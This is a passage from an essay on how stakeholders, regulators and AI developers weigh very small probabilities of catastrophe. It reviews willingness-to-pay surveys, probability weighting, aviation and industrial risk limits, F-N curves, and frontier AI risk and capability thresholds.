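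The essay also argues that some catastrophes cannot be defined precisely enough. No finite simulation can confirm the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might recover later. A safety specification can avoid this problem by naming an observable event, such as a given number of deaths within ten years.

How much this uncertainty matters to the parties choosing among A, B and C depends on the decision they face. Suppose they know only that the residual error e is the same for B and C and lies between one in ten million and one in 10,000. On a linear scale, C still beats B at a stake of about 250,000 across the whole range. On a logarithmic scale, C's lead could be anything from 1.04 nines at the bottom of the range to 0.004 at the top. For someone with a stake of a million, C is well worth having at the bottom of the range but far worse than no system at the top, so the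 parties have to estimate e to decide whether to deploy any system.

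## What people's concern about rare disasters tracks

Stakeholders bring their existing attitudes toward very small risks to a bargain, whatever scale they ought to use. Researchers have measured these attitudes for decades, usually by asking what people would pay to reduce a risk or insure against it. The answers could follow the linear scale, so that payment is proportional to the probability removed, or the log-risk scale, so that every nine is worth the same. They could also follow a *threshold* pattern, in which people ignore any risk below a certain level and take higher risks seriously, or a *flat* pattern, in which people react to the possibility of a disaster regardless of its probability.

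| Pattern | Value of moving from A to B, compared with B to C | Value of eliminating the risk altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,000 times as much | Proportional to the risk |
| Logarithmic | The same | Infinite |
| Threshold | Only a move that crosses the line has any value | Nothing if the risk is already below the line |
| Flat | Neither move has any value | The same for A, B and C |

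Nobody pays an infinite sum, so the logarithmic pattern can hold only down to some minimum probability. The flat pattern can't hold strictly either, because people in surveys pay for reductions that stop short of zero. In practice, it means that they pay much the same for a reduction of any size.

### Paying for more safety

Most of the evidence comes from *contingent valuation*, a kind of survey in which people say what they would pay for something they can't normally buy. In the 1990s, James Hammitt and John Graham, risk analysts at Harvard, used telephone surveys to test whether the answers depend on the size of a risk. *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives some of their results for air bags. Respondents would pay only 23% more to lower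 their risk of death by 10 in 10,000 than by 5 in 10,000. When the starting risk was higher, they would pay 6% more for a reduction of 15 in 10,000 than for one of 10 in 10,000, although a proportional response would have been 50% more. Poor arithmetic was part of the reason, since 32% of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000.

Other surveys also found that the amount people would pay depends little on how much the risk falls. In a 1985 study of road safety, people would pay about as much to reduce the risk of a bus trip by 1 in 100,000 as by 7 in 100,000. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) cites a later survey on serious road injuries, in which tripling the reduction from 4 to 12 in 100,000 raised the payment by 20%. In a study of hazardous waste, people even offered less money for larger reductions in the risk of death.

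These reductions differed by only small factors, so people might still notice a difference of several nines. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested a much wider range, using serious accidents at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, people offered the same average insurance premium whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. They also offered about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. This counts against both scales, because concern that followed a logarithmic scale would also have fallen, by an equal amount at each step.

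Each participant saw only one of the figures, and a tiny probability is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to. But seeing the figures side by side does not ensure that people respond in proportion. In the road safety study, each participant valued several risk reductions, and more than 40% gave the same answer even when the probability changed greatly. Kunreuther and colleagues conclude that people can tell low probabilities apart only if they have fairly rich information, such as descriptions of familiar accidents placed along the probability scale.

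Answers like these are useless for working out someone's stake. Suppose a stakeholder says she would give up 1% of the attainable benefit to eliminate B's risk and, in a separate interview, 1% to eliminate C's. On a linear scale, her first answer implies a stake of 10,000 and her second a stake of 10 million.

People may judge risks better when they spend their own money. Sunstein notes that car prices reflect differences in the risk of serious accidents. He suggests that markets can do this even if most buyers ignore those differences, because a minority who pay attention can move the price. There is no such market for catastrophes that nobody has yet experienced.

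### Ladders and dots

If people answer badly because they cannot picture the numbers, a visual aid should help. Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham tested this, and the EPA proceedings contain their preliminary results. They interviewed 1,104 Americans by telephone about a side-impact air bag, after mailing most of them a visual aid. They told some respondents that the air bag would lower their annual risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000. The first reduction is twice as large, so people would pay twice as much for it if their payments were proportional to the reduction in risk.

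One group received a ladder of risks with a logarithmic scale, and another received a ladder with a linear scale. The ladders included familiar dangers, such as dying in a fire (1.5 in 100,000 a year), and pictures to show that one death in 10,000 is like one death in a small town. A third group received a sheet with 25,000 dots, and the other respondents received nothing.

| Visual aid | People | Payment for the larger reduction, as a multiple of the smaller |
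|---|---|---|
| 25,000 dots | 275 | 1.92 |
| Logarithmic ladder | 264 | 1.65 |
| Linear ladder | 288 | 1.37 |
| None | 277 | 1.10 |

In the published version, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) report that all three aids made people sensitive to the size of the reduction. The payments were consistent with proportionality for the dots and the logarithmic ladder, but not for the linear ladder. This is weak evidence that a logarithmic display can produce linear concern, which would illustrate why display and concern are separate questions. With fewer than 300 people in each group, the gap between 1.65 and 1.37 could easily be chance.

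The survey also cannot distinguish proportional from logarithmic concern. Going from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000 adds 0.222 nines, and going from 2.0 to 1.5 adds 0.125, so someone who values each nine equally would pay 1.78 times as much for the larger reduction. The results for the dots and the logarithmic ladder lie on either side of that figure, and both are compatible with either theory. To separate the theories, researchers would have to use very different starting points. They could ask one group how much they would pay to reduce a risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and another how much they would pay to reduce it from one in 100,000 to one in a million. If concern is proportional, the first group would pay a hundred times as much as the second, but if it is logarithmic, both would pay the same.

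Dots don't always work either. When other researchers used them to ask about the risk of dying from a cardiac arrest outside hospital, people offered to pay less for the larger reduction in risk. An analogy with communities of different sizes also didn't make people offer more for larger reductions. Hammitt and Graham had earlier compared probabilities to minutes in a year, so that 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes. People who heard the comparison were no more sensitive to the size of the risk than people who didn't.

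### Frightening outcomes

Fear seems to make people even less sensitive to probability. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine facing some chance of a $20 penalty. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is close to proportional. When the researchers replaced the penalty with a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the payment by less than half.

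Sunstein and Zeckhauser ran a similar test with rarer and more serious harm. They asked Harvard law students what they would pay to eliminate a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that it was cancer, while others read a gruesome description of how it would kill them. These are the average answers:

| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
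| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

With the plain description, a tenfold smaller risk reduced the average payment by about three-quarters. With the vivid description, it reduced the average by only 16%, and the median payment was higher for the smaller risk. The groups were tiny, one with only 13 students, so the exact figures are unreliable. An earlier run at the University of Chicago produced the same pattern but was also too small to be conclusive.

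Anger can have a similar effect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a study that compared people's responses to radiation from nuclear waste, which somebody else has imposed, and from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. Changing the source from radon to nuclear waste affected responses about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in risk.

### Ignoring a risk or overpaying

Average responses to unlikely losses can hide large differences between people. According to Sunstein, responses in insurance experiments fall into two clusters. Some people treat the risk as zero and offer little or nothing for insurance, while others offer much more than the expected loss. *High Stakes Decision Making* also reports that many people in laboratory experiments bid zero for insurance and warranties.

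A group's average concern can follow a logarithmic scale even if no individual's concern does. Suppose each person pays the same fixed sum to avoid any risk above her threshold and nothing to avoid a smaller one. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, each tenfold reduction in risk within that range takes it below the thresholds of another sixth of the group. The average payment therefore falls by the same amount each time, as it would on the log-risk scale. To find out what individuals care about, researchers need to ask each person about several probabilities.

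The period a risk covers also affects whether it falls below someone's threshold. Sunstein mentions a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, the chance of dying is about one in 100.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey, which flooded parts of Texas in 2017, had flood insurance. Officials usually state flood risk per year, and a 1% annual chance may seem too small to worry about, though it amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. In six experiments with real payments, Chaudhry and colleagues found that people chose protection more often when they saw the total risk over a longer period. The effect persisted when people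 made the choice repeatedly and saw whether a loss had occurred. But people were less sensitive to the size of the total when it covered a longer period, so their choices did not depend only on that total.

Some people seem to put the threshold at zero. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 online participants between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth 10 cents per thousand. Some participants chose between a gamble with no risk of loss and a more generous one with about a one in 1,000 chance of losing everything, and they slightly preferred the safe gamble. The others could lose all their points in either gamble, with a probability of one in 10,000 in the less generous gamble and fifteen times that in the more generous one. Most of these participants chose the more dangerous gamble.

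The dangerous gamble had the higher expected value for anyone with fewer than 5,000 points, so choosing it wasn't always a mistake. But people with 7,000 points chose it about as often as people with 3,000. When Perfors and Van Dam made the risks ten times larger for another 485 people, the safer gamble had the higher expected value for everyone. A small majority of those who faced two risky gambles still chose the more dangerous one.

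The participants also chose a strategy for 2,000 rounds. At the original odds, playing the dangerous gamble every time has a 95% chance of wiping out the points at least once, compared with 18% for the safer one. Among people who faced these two gambles and stuck with one, slightly more than half picked the dangerous one. Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people notice whether a risk exists but barely register differences between tiny probabilities. But their participants had only 30 to 70 cents to lose at the start, and someone who faces ruin or death may think harder.

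If stakeholders did respond to our systems in the same way, they would choose A, because all three systems carry some risk and A delivers the most benefit. If they could also choose to have no system, some would do that instead. In either case, they would hardly care about the difference between B and C.

The clearest examples of a threshold at zero are the people in Olivier Chanel's pill experiment who said they would not swallow a pill at any odds, though the offer was hypothetical. Blasco and Chichilnisky report such refusals in both the original 1998 experiment and another in 2009. Chichilnisky's axioms can represent this attitude.

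### Probability weighting

Psychologists and economists often describe attitudes to risk using *probability weighting*. Expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, instead multiplies the value of each outcome by a *decision weight* that is not proportional to the probability. As *Exaggerated Risk* explains, people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. This would explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, even though each usually costs more than it pays back on average.

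In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed the following formula for the weight of a probability r:

w(r) = r^γ / (r^γ + (1 − r)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, they estimated γ at 0.69. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. When r is tiny, the denominator is almost 1 and the weight is almost exactly r^0.69. The economist Drazen Prelec suggested a different curve in 1998:

w(r) = exp(−(−ln r)^α)

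A typical value of α is 0.65. The two curves are similar over the range that experiments usually cover. At a probability of 5% they give weights of 11% and 13%, and at 50% both give about 45%. For our three systems they are very different:

| System | Catastrophe probability | Weight (Tversky and Kahneman) | Weight (Prelec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 119 | 1 in 34 |
| B | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 13,800 | 1 in 247 |
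| C | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 1,300 |

B's probability of catastrophe is a thousand times C's, but its weight is nearly 120 times C's on Tversky and Kahneman's curve and only about five times C's on Prelec's. If these weights replace r in the formula for expected utility, C beats B at a stake of about 3,500 on Tversky and Kahneman's curve and about 76 on Prelec's, instead of 250,000.

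Neither figure is very reliable. Perfors and Van Dam found that most laboratory studies of "rare" events use probabilities of 5% or more, and the smallest they could find were around one in 200. C's probability, one in a billion, is five million times smaller. Two curves that fit the data about equally well can therefore give weights for a risk that small that differ more than a thousandfold. Kahneman and Tversky themselves warned in 1979 that people either ignore or overweight extremely unlikely events. That pattern fits the two clusters in the insurance experiments, but no smooth curve can represent it.

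People's concern also depends on how they learn about a risk. They tend to overweight small probabilities when told the figure, but to underweight them when they learn from experience, because most people have never experienced the disaster. Perfors and Van Dam give the example of motorcycling, which they say kills around one rider in 10,000. Most people never know anyone who died that way, and those who do may greatly overestimate the danger.

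In 2012 Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney reviewed such distortions across a range of tasks, including judging frequencies and choosing between gambles. They found that the log-odds of the probability or frequency people seem to use are often a straight-line function of the log-odds of the true one. Tversky and Kahneman's curve is very close to such a line for small probabilities, with a slope of 0.69.

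The straight line does not support the log-risk scale, because concern is proportional to the weight itself, not to its logarithm. With a slope of 0.69, each extra nine *divides* concern by about five. The linear scale would divide it by ten, and the log-risk scale would *subtract* the same amount each time. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, moving from A to B is worth about 116 times as much as moving from B to C, compared with 1,000 times as much on the linear scale and the same amount on the log-risk scale.

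### The risk of AI catastrophe that people say they accept

A few surveys have asked about AI directly. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

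On a linear scale, refusing a 1% risk implies a stake more than 100 times the benefits on offer. Anyone with a stake that high should prefer B to A, but refusing the 1% risk doesn't show how many of these people would insist on C, which requires a stake of about 250,000 times the benefits.

The question about delay doesn't show which scale people use either. Reducing the risk from 5% to 0.5% removes 4.5 percentage points and adds one nine of safety, so someone could support the delay out of either linear or logarithmic concern. A more informative survey would also ask some respondents about a ten-year delay that reduces the risk from 0.005% to 0.0005%. If support were still 80%, that would be evidence against linear concern, but people could be either counting nines or ignoring the numbers.

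The survey also found that 94% of Australians expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel translates this into a risk of death of one in 30 million per flight, or about 7.5 nines, and says that expert assessments of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher. Such ratios depend heavily on the exposure, and here the aviation figure covers a single flight, while the expert estimates of a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe cover the period until 2100. People can also ask for the safety of an airliner without having a number in mind, so their answer is good evidence that they want strict standards, but a negotiator shouldn't treat it as a considered preference for one in 30 million over one in a million.

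### Values or errors?

Sunstein considers neglect of probability a mistake, because it is not fully rational to treat a 1% chance of harm as nearly the same as a 99% chance. He still thinks an individual may sensibly ignore a risk of one in 500,000, since she has better things to think about. But a government that ignores the same risk to each of 200 million people should expect 400 of them to suffer the harm.

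Overreaction can also do damage. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that people who drive because they are afraid of flying put themselves in greater danger. In 2002, when a sniper was shooting people around Washington, D.C., some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which almost certainly increased their overall risk of death.

People offer more for flight insurance that covers only terrorism than for flight insurance that covers every cause of death, including terrorism. No reasonable values could justify this. Many of people's other answers about risk change with the wording or the visual aid, even though the risk is the same. If people pay in closer proportion to a risk once they can picture it, they were probably confused about the numbers before.

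There are also good reasons not to dismiss what people say. Fear is unpleasant in itself, and Sunstein accepts that a government may be justified in reducing a risk partly to reduce fear, if the benefit is worth the cost. People also care about who created a risk and whether they agreed to it, which may be why nuclear waste angers them more than radon does. A linear scale can include both concerns, and neither is a reason to ignore the probability. The dread people feel while a system operates lowers the value of ordinary operation, and the wrong of imposing a disaster on people makes the disaster worse, which raises L.

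Distrust is a better defence of flat answers. Someone who hears that a chemical plant has a one-in-ten-million risk may suspect that the calculation is wrong. If she adds one in 10,000 to allow for error, risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million all come to about one in 10,000, and she should pay almost the same to insure against each. That would fit one of Kunreuther and colleagues' results even if her concern were perfectly linear, but it wouldn't explain the other. People offered about the same premium for risks of 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000, though the first is still 14 times as large after the same allowance. Distrust seems even less likely to explain why people pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock as a 99% chance.

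The hardest case is a person who understands the numbers, believes them and still refuses a one-in-a-billion risk on any terms. Sunstein concedes that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability, but this person accepts the stated odds, so that doesn't apply to her. She could reject the independence axiom and say that it matters to her whether a catastrophe is possible at all. But none of her other choices eliminates all risk of catastrophe, so she has to explain why this one should.

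A negotiator can at least find out which kind of answer the stakeholder is giving. She can show the stakeholder several risks together, on a logarithmic ladder and as expected deaths, and ask how much removing each one would be worth. If the stakeholder offers 1% of the benefit for both B's risk and C's, the negotiator can point out that one answer implies a stake of 10,000 and the other a stake of ten million, and ask which is closer to the stakeholder's view. Many people will revise one of their answers. If the stakeholder keeps both and can explain why, the case for treating them as her values is much stronger.

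## What regulators and AI developers track

Regulators have to choose limits, publish them and apply them for decades, so their attitude to small risks is easier to examine than a survey respondent's. The way they add up risks and the amounts they make companies spend to reduce them mostly fit the linear scale, even though many of their limits are powers of ten, which can suggest a logarithmic one.

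### Limits in powers of ten

One of the strictest limits applies to airliners. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, sorts failures by their effects and gives a rough maximum for the average probability of each kind.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
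| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

Each step in severity lowers the probability limit a hundredfold. Someone who used a linear scale and considered a crash a million times as bad as some discomfort for the passengers would choose the same limits, though the FAA doesn't claim that a crash is that much worse.

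Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from past accident rates. According to European guidance on the equivalent rule, airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new airplanes to do no worse, so all the systems on an airplane together could cause a disaster at most once in ten million hours. They assumed there were about 100 ways for this to happen and gave each an equal share, which is once in a billion hours.

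Manufacturers also have to add probabilities when they check a design. In one of the FAA's worked examples, seven combinations of faults can each cause the same catastrophe. Their probabilities add up to 2.2 in a billion for a flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, just within the limit. Counting the nines for each combination wouldn't show whether the total is within the limit, because each would still have at least nine nines if there were 700 such combinations and the total were far too high.

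The design in the example fails the FAA's requirements anyway. One of its faults could go unnoticed for many flights and has a probability of four in 1,000, while the FAA allows at most one in 1,000 for such hidden faults. The FAA has other rules that don't depend on the total. With narrow exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also insufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. These rules make sense as protection against mistakes in the calculation.

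Space regulators also add risks together. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the United States used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that a nuclear power plant should increase a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1% of the existing risk. When the commission set the goal, an American's risk of accidental death was about five in 10,000 a year, so in practice the goal limits the added risk to an absolute amount, about one in two million a year.

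Engineers come closest to counting nines when they use the *safety integrity levels* of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. If a system acts only in emergencies, level 1 means that it fails in between one in ten and one in 100 of them. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 system fails in between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. (For systems in constant use, level 4 means between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours.)

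The levels are logarithmic, but engineers can find the one they need with linear reasoning. Suppose a chemical reactor would explode once in ten years without an emergency shutdown system, and the operator can accept one explosion in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most one in 5,000 emergencies, which requires level 3. If an explosion would kill ten times as many people and the operator wants the same expected number of deaths, the limit becomes one in 50,000 and the system must reach level 4.

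### Intolerable, tolerable and acceptable

The British scheme divides risks into three zones. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, developed it for nuclear power stations and set it out for industry in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It is still central to how the Office for Nuclear Regulation makes decisions. Under the limits Koessler and colleagues give for a member of the public, an annual risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

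HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* shows how this test works. The regulator wrote it for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn it. The guidance sets the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant, and a new valve would lower each person's annual risk of death by one in a million. Over 20 years the valve would prevent 0.2 deaths on average, so its benefit is £330,000.

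The operator may have to spend more than that, because HSE multiplies the benefit by a factor that is at least 1 and rises with the level of risk, perhaps to 10. According to the guidance, it is unclear how quickly the factor should rise. If the neighbours already face a risk of nearly one in 10,000, the operator might have to buy the valve even if it costs £3.3 million. If they face a risk of two in a million, it might not have to pay much more than £330,000.

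The log-risk scale would reverse these priorities. The valve adds only 0.004 nines for the neighbours in greater danger, but 0.3 nines for those already fairly safe. Someone who valued each nine equally would pay about 70 times as much for the valve to protect the safer neighbours. HSE departs from the linear scale in the opposite direction, by giving extra weight to reducing high risks.

HSE follows thresholds at the edges of the middle zone. In the top zone it demands reductions almost regardless of cost. In the bottom zone it generally asks only for good practice, though operators should still consider obvious, cheap improvements. If r were the annual risk that a system kills one particular neighbour, A would be intolerable, B would be on the border of the bottom zone and C would be well inside it. A regulator using these limits would have little reason to ask for C's three extra nines,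 though that could change if a single accident might kill thousands.

### Reading an F-N curve

For accidents with many victims, regulators often use an *F-N curve*, a chart that shows how often accidents kill N or more people. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the annual frequency, F. Both axes are logarithmic, because the rarest and largest accidents would be impossible to read on linear axes. A regulator can draw a straight line across the chart and require a site's curve to stay below it.

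HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is more likely than one in 5,000 per year. Its guidance extends this point along a line with a slope of −1, so that ten times as many deaths require a tenth of the frequency. For 500 or more deaths, the limit is therefore one in 50,000. Multiplying frequency by deaths gives 0.01 at both points. The equation of the line on the chart is

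log F = log 0.01 − log N

which is just another way to write F × N = 0.01. The logarithms are in the chart and not in the regulator's concern.

F × N is only a rough guide to expected deaths, because F includes accidents that kill more than N people. Adding up F for every value of N gives the exact figure. An accident that kills three people is counted at N = 1, N = 2 and N = 3, so the sum counts each death once. For a site exactly on HSE's line, with accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, the sum is 0.075 deaths a year. HSE's guidance gives the corresponding limit as 75,000, which matches if the unit is deaths per million years.

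The Dutch nuclear limit has a slope of −2. It allows an annual probability of one in 100,000 for an accident with ten deaths, and the allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. Koessler and colleagues call this an exponential decrease, but the allowed probability is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths. The table compares the Dutch limit with a line of slope −1 that starts from the same point.

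| Deaths | Limit with slope −1 | Frequency × deaths | Limit with slope −2 | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 billion | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

The last row goes far beyond anything the Dutch regulator considered. The two lines start at the same point but are nearly nine orders of magnitude apart by this row, which shows how much the slope matters for extreme catastrophes. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year for destroying the world is based on the same proportional reasoning as the line with slope −1.

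Even the steeper line is linear in probability. It weights an accident by its frequency times the *square* of the number of deaths, so halving the frequency still halves the regulator's concern. The squaring applies to the accident's severity, and a stakeholder who agrees with it can include it in L.

Even a limit line with a slope of −1 can produce inconsistent decisions. Under the first limit in the table, a plant with an annual probability of 1.5 in 100,000 of killing exactly ten people fails, and so does a plant with an annual probability of 1.5 in a million of killing exactly 100. But a third site that operates like the first plant for half of each year and like the second for the other half passes, because its annual probability is 0.825 in 100,000 of killing ten or more people and 0.75 in a million of killing 100 or more. A regulator who rejects both plants but accepts half a year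 of each violates the independence axiom. Comparing expected deaths avoids this inconsistency, because all three sites have the same number.

### Extra aversion to large accidents

There are good reasons to think that one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that each kill one. A large accident can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a town, and the survivors may lose the people who would otherwise have helped them. HSE's guidance also mentions public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. Koessler and colleagues consider it prudent to have a larger safety margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

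The case against extra aversion to large accidents is that each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. With a slope of −2, preventing one accident that kills 100 people is worth as much as preventing 100 accidents that kill ten people each. A regulator who applied this slope would let 1,000 people die in small accidents to save 100 in a large one, and the families of the 1,000 could fairly object that their relatives were given much less protection.

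HSE moved away from explicit aversion to accidents with many deaths after researchers questioned that approach. In its guidance, HSE tells inspectors to rely on expected deaths and says its policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk purely because one accident could kill many people.

For ordinary industrial accidents, HSE's position seems right. If a large accident would also close the region's only hospital, an analyst can estimate that harm and add it to the deaths. Squaring the number of deaths is a poor substitute, because nothing suggests that these further harms grow with the square. The argument for extra aversion is much stronger when a catastrophe would end a society or humanity. But the additional loss is then the loss of their future, which would occur only if nearly everyone died and would not build gradually between ten deaths and 1,000.

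Regulators disagree widely about what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances were the most lenient, with one in 10,000 unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations were the strictest, with one in a billion unacceptable and one in 100 billion acceptable. If r were the annual probability that one of our systems kills 1,000 people, B would just meet the British standard for acceptable risk, while even C would be right at the Swiss threshold for unacceptable risk.

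These differences may partly reflect what each limit would cost and achieve, but few regulators seem to have calculated those costs and benefits systematically. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries.

### Setting a threshold for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers also state how much risk is too much. A *risk threshold* might specify that a system must not raise the probability of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points, which is a limit on the linear scale. They contrast this with a *capability threshold*, which requires additional safeguards once a model can do a specific thing, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon.

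"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capabilities are easier to test than risks, and use risk thresholds to help set them. Suppose a developer will accept an added annual risk of one in 100,000 that somebody carries out a biological attack with its model's help. If ten groups a year would try, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than about one in a million. The developer then has to judge what level of biological skill in a model would raise the chance by that much, and require stronger safeguards before any model reaches that level.

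Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone could make that judgement reliably, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Developers would also have an incentive to produce low estimates, which regulators might have to check by making their own. But a developer that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. A common unit such as expected deaths also lets the developer compare different dangers. If its thresholds for hacking and biology correspond to very different levels of risk, it can shift effort to where it would save more lives.

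Regulators insist that developers measure increases in risk in absolute terms. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so if deaths from each rose by 5%, heart attacks would cause far more of the additional deaths. On a logarithmic scale, the two increases would be the same size.

The choice of scale matters a great deal when several companies are building dangerous systems. Suppose other developers' systems already pose a one-in-1,000 risk of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, and a new system would add one in 10,000. The new system would add 800,000 expected deaths but lower the world's safety by only 0.04 nines, which sounds tolerable. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts its competitors' future systems as part of the background risk, all of them may act recklessly because they expect the others to.

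### What developers have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none combined a severity of harm with a probability.

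Several developers described the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. None of these descriptions would help anyone choose among A, B and C, which could all cause the same catastrophe and differ only in its probability.

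The capability thresholds were mostly verbal too. Many depended on whether a model would give an attacker "meaningful uplift", but the developers didn't explain how much help that was. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI was one exception. A model would reach it by helping to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. But no developer gave a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. No developer justified its thresholds by showing that the remaining risk would be below a stated limit, either.

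These scores measure companies' written policies, and a developer could be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark was deliberately ambitious for a young industry. Some of the policies have since changed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

Developers can reasonably leave out probabilities because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. But a company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it names a number. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't name one sets its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot easily see when that tolerance loosens. Some developers' policies also took competitors' actions into account. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another company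 had already developed a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Laws increasingly refer to these policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague policy is hard to violate. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, whose final version appeared in July 2025. Signatories are expected to define measurable tiers of model capability for each serious risk. They may add estimates of the risk itself, but the code does not set an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

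A regulator could copy a numerical limit from another industry, but would first have to choose between limits as far apart as the British and Swiss ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because no other industry may offer comparable benefits. They describe an attempt at one in shipping, where regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death and applied the same ratio to ships. For AI, this method would leave out benefits that don't appear in a company's revenue, such as scientific discoveries that other people use.

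## Fanaticism about tiny probabilities

On a linear scale, a stakeholder prefers C to B once her stake passes about 250,000. With a larger stake, she would give up the same quarter of the benefit to remove a much smaller risk. If stakes can grow without limit, no probability is too small to justify a large sacrifice. Philosophers call this conclusion *fanaticism*.

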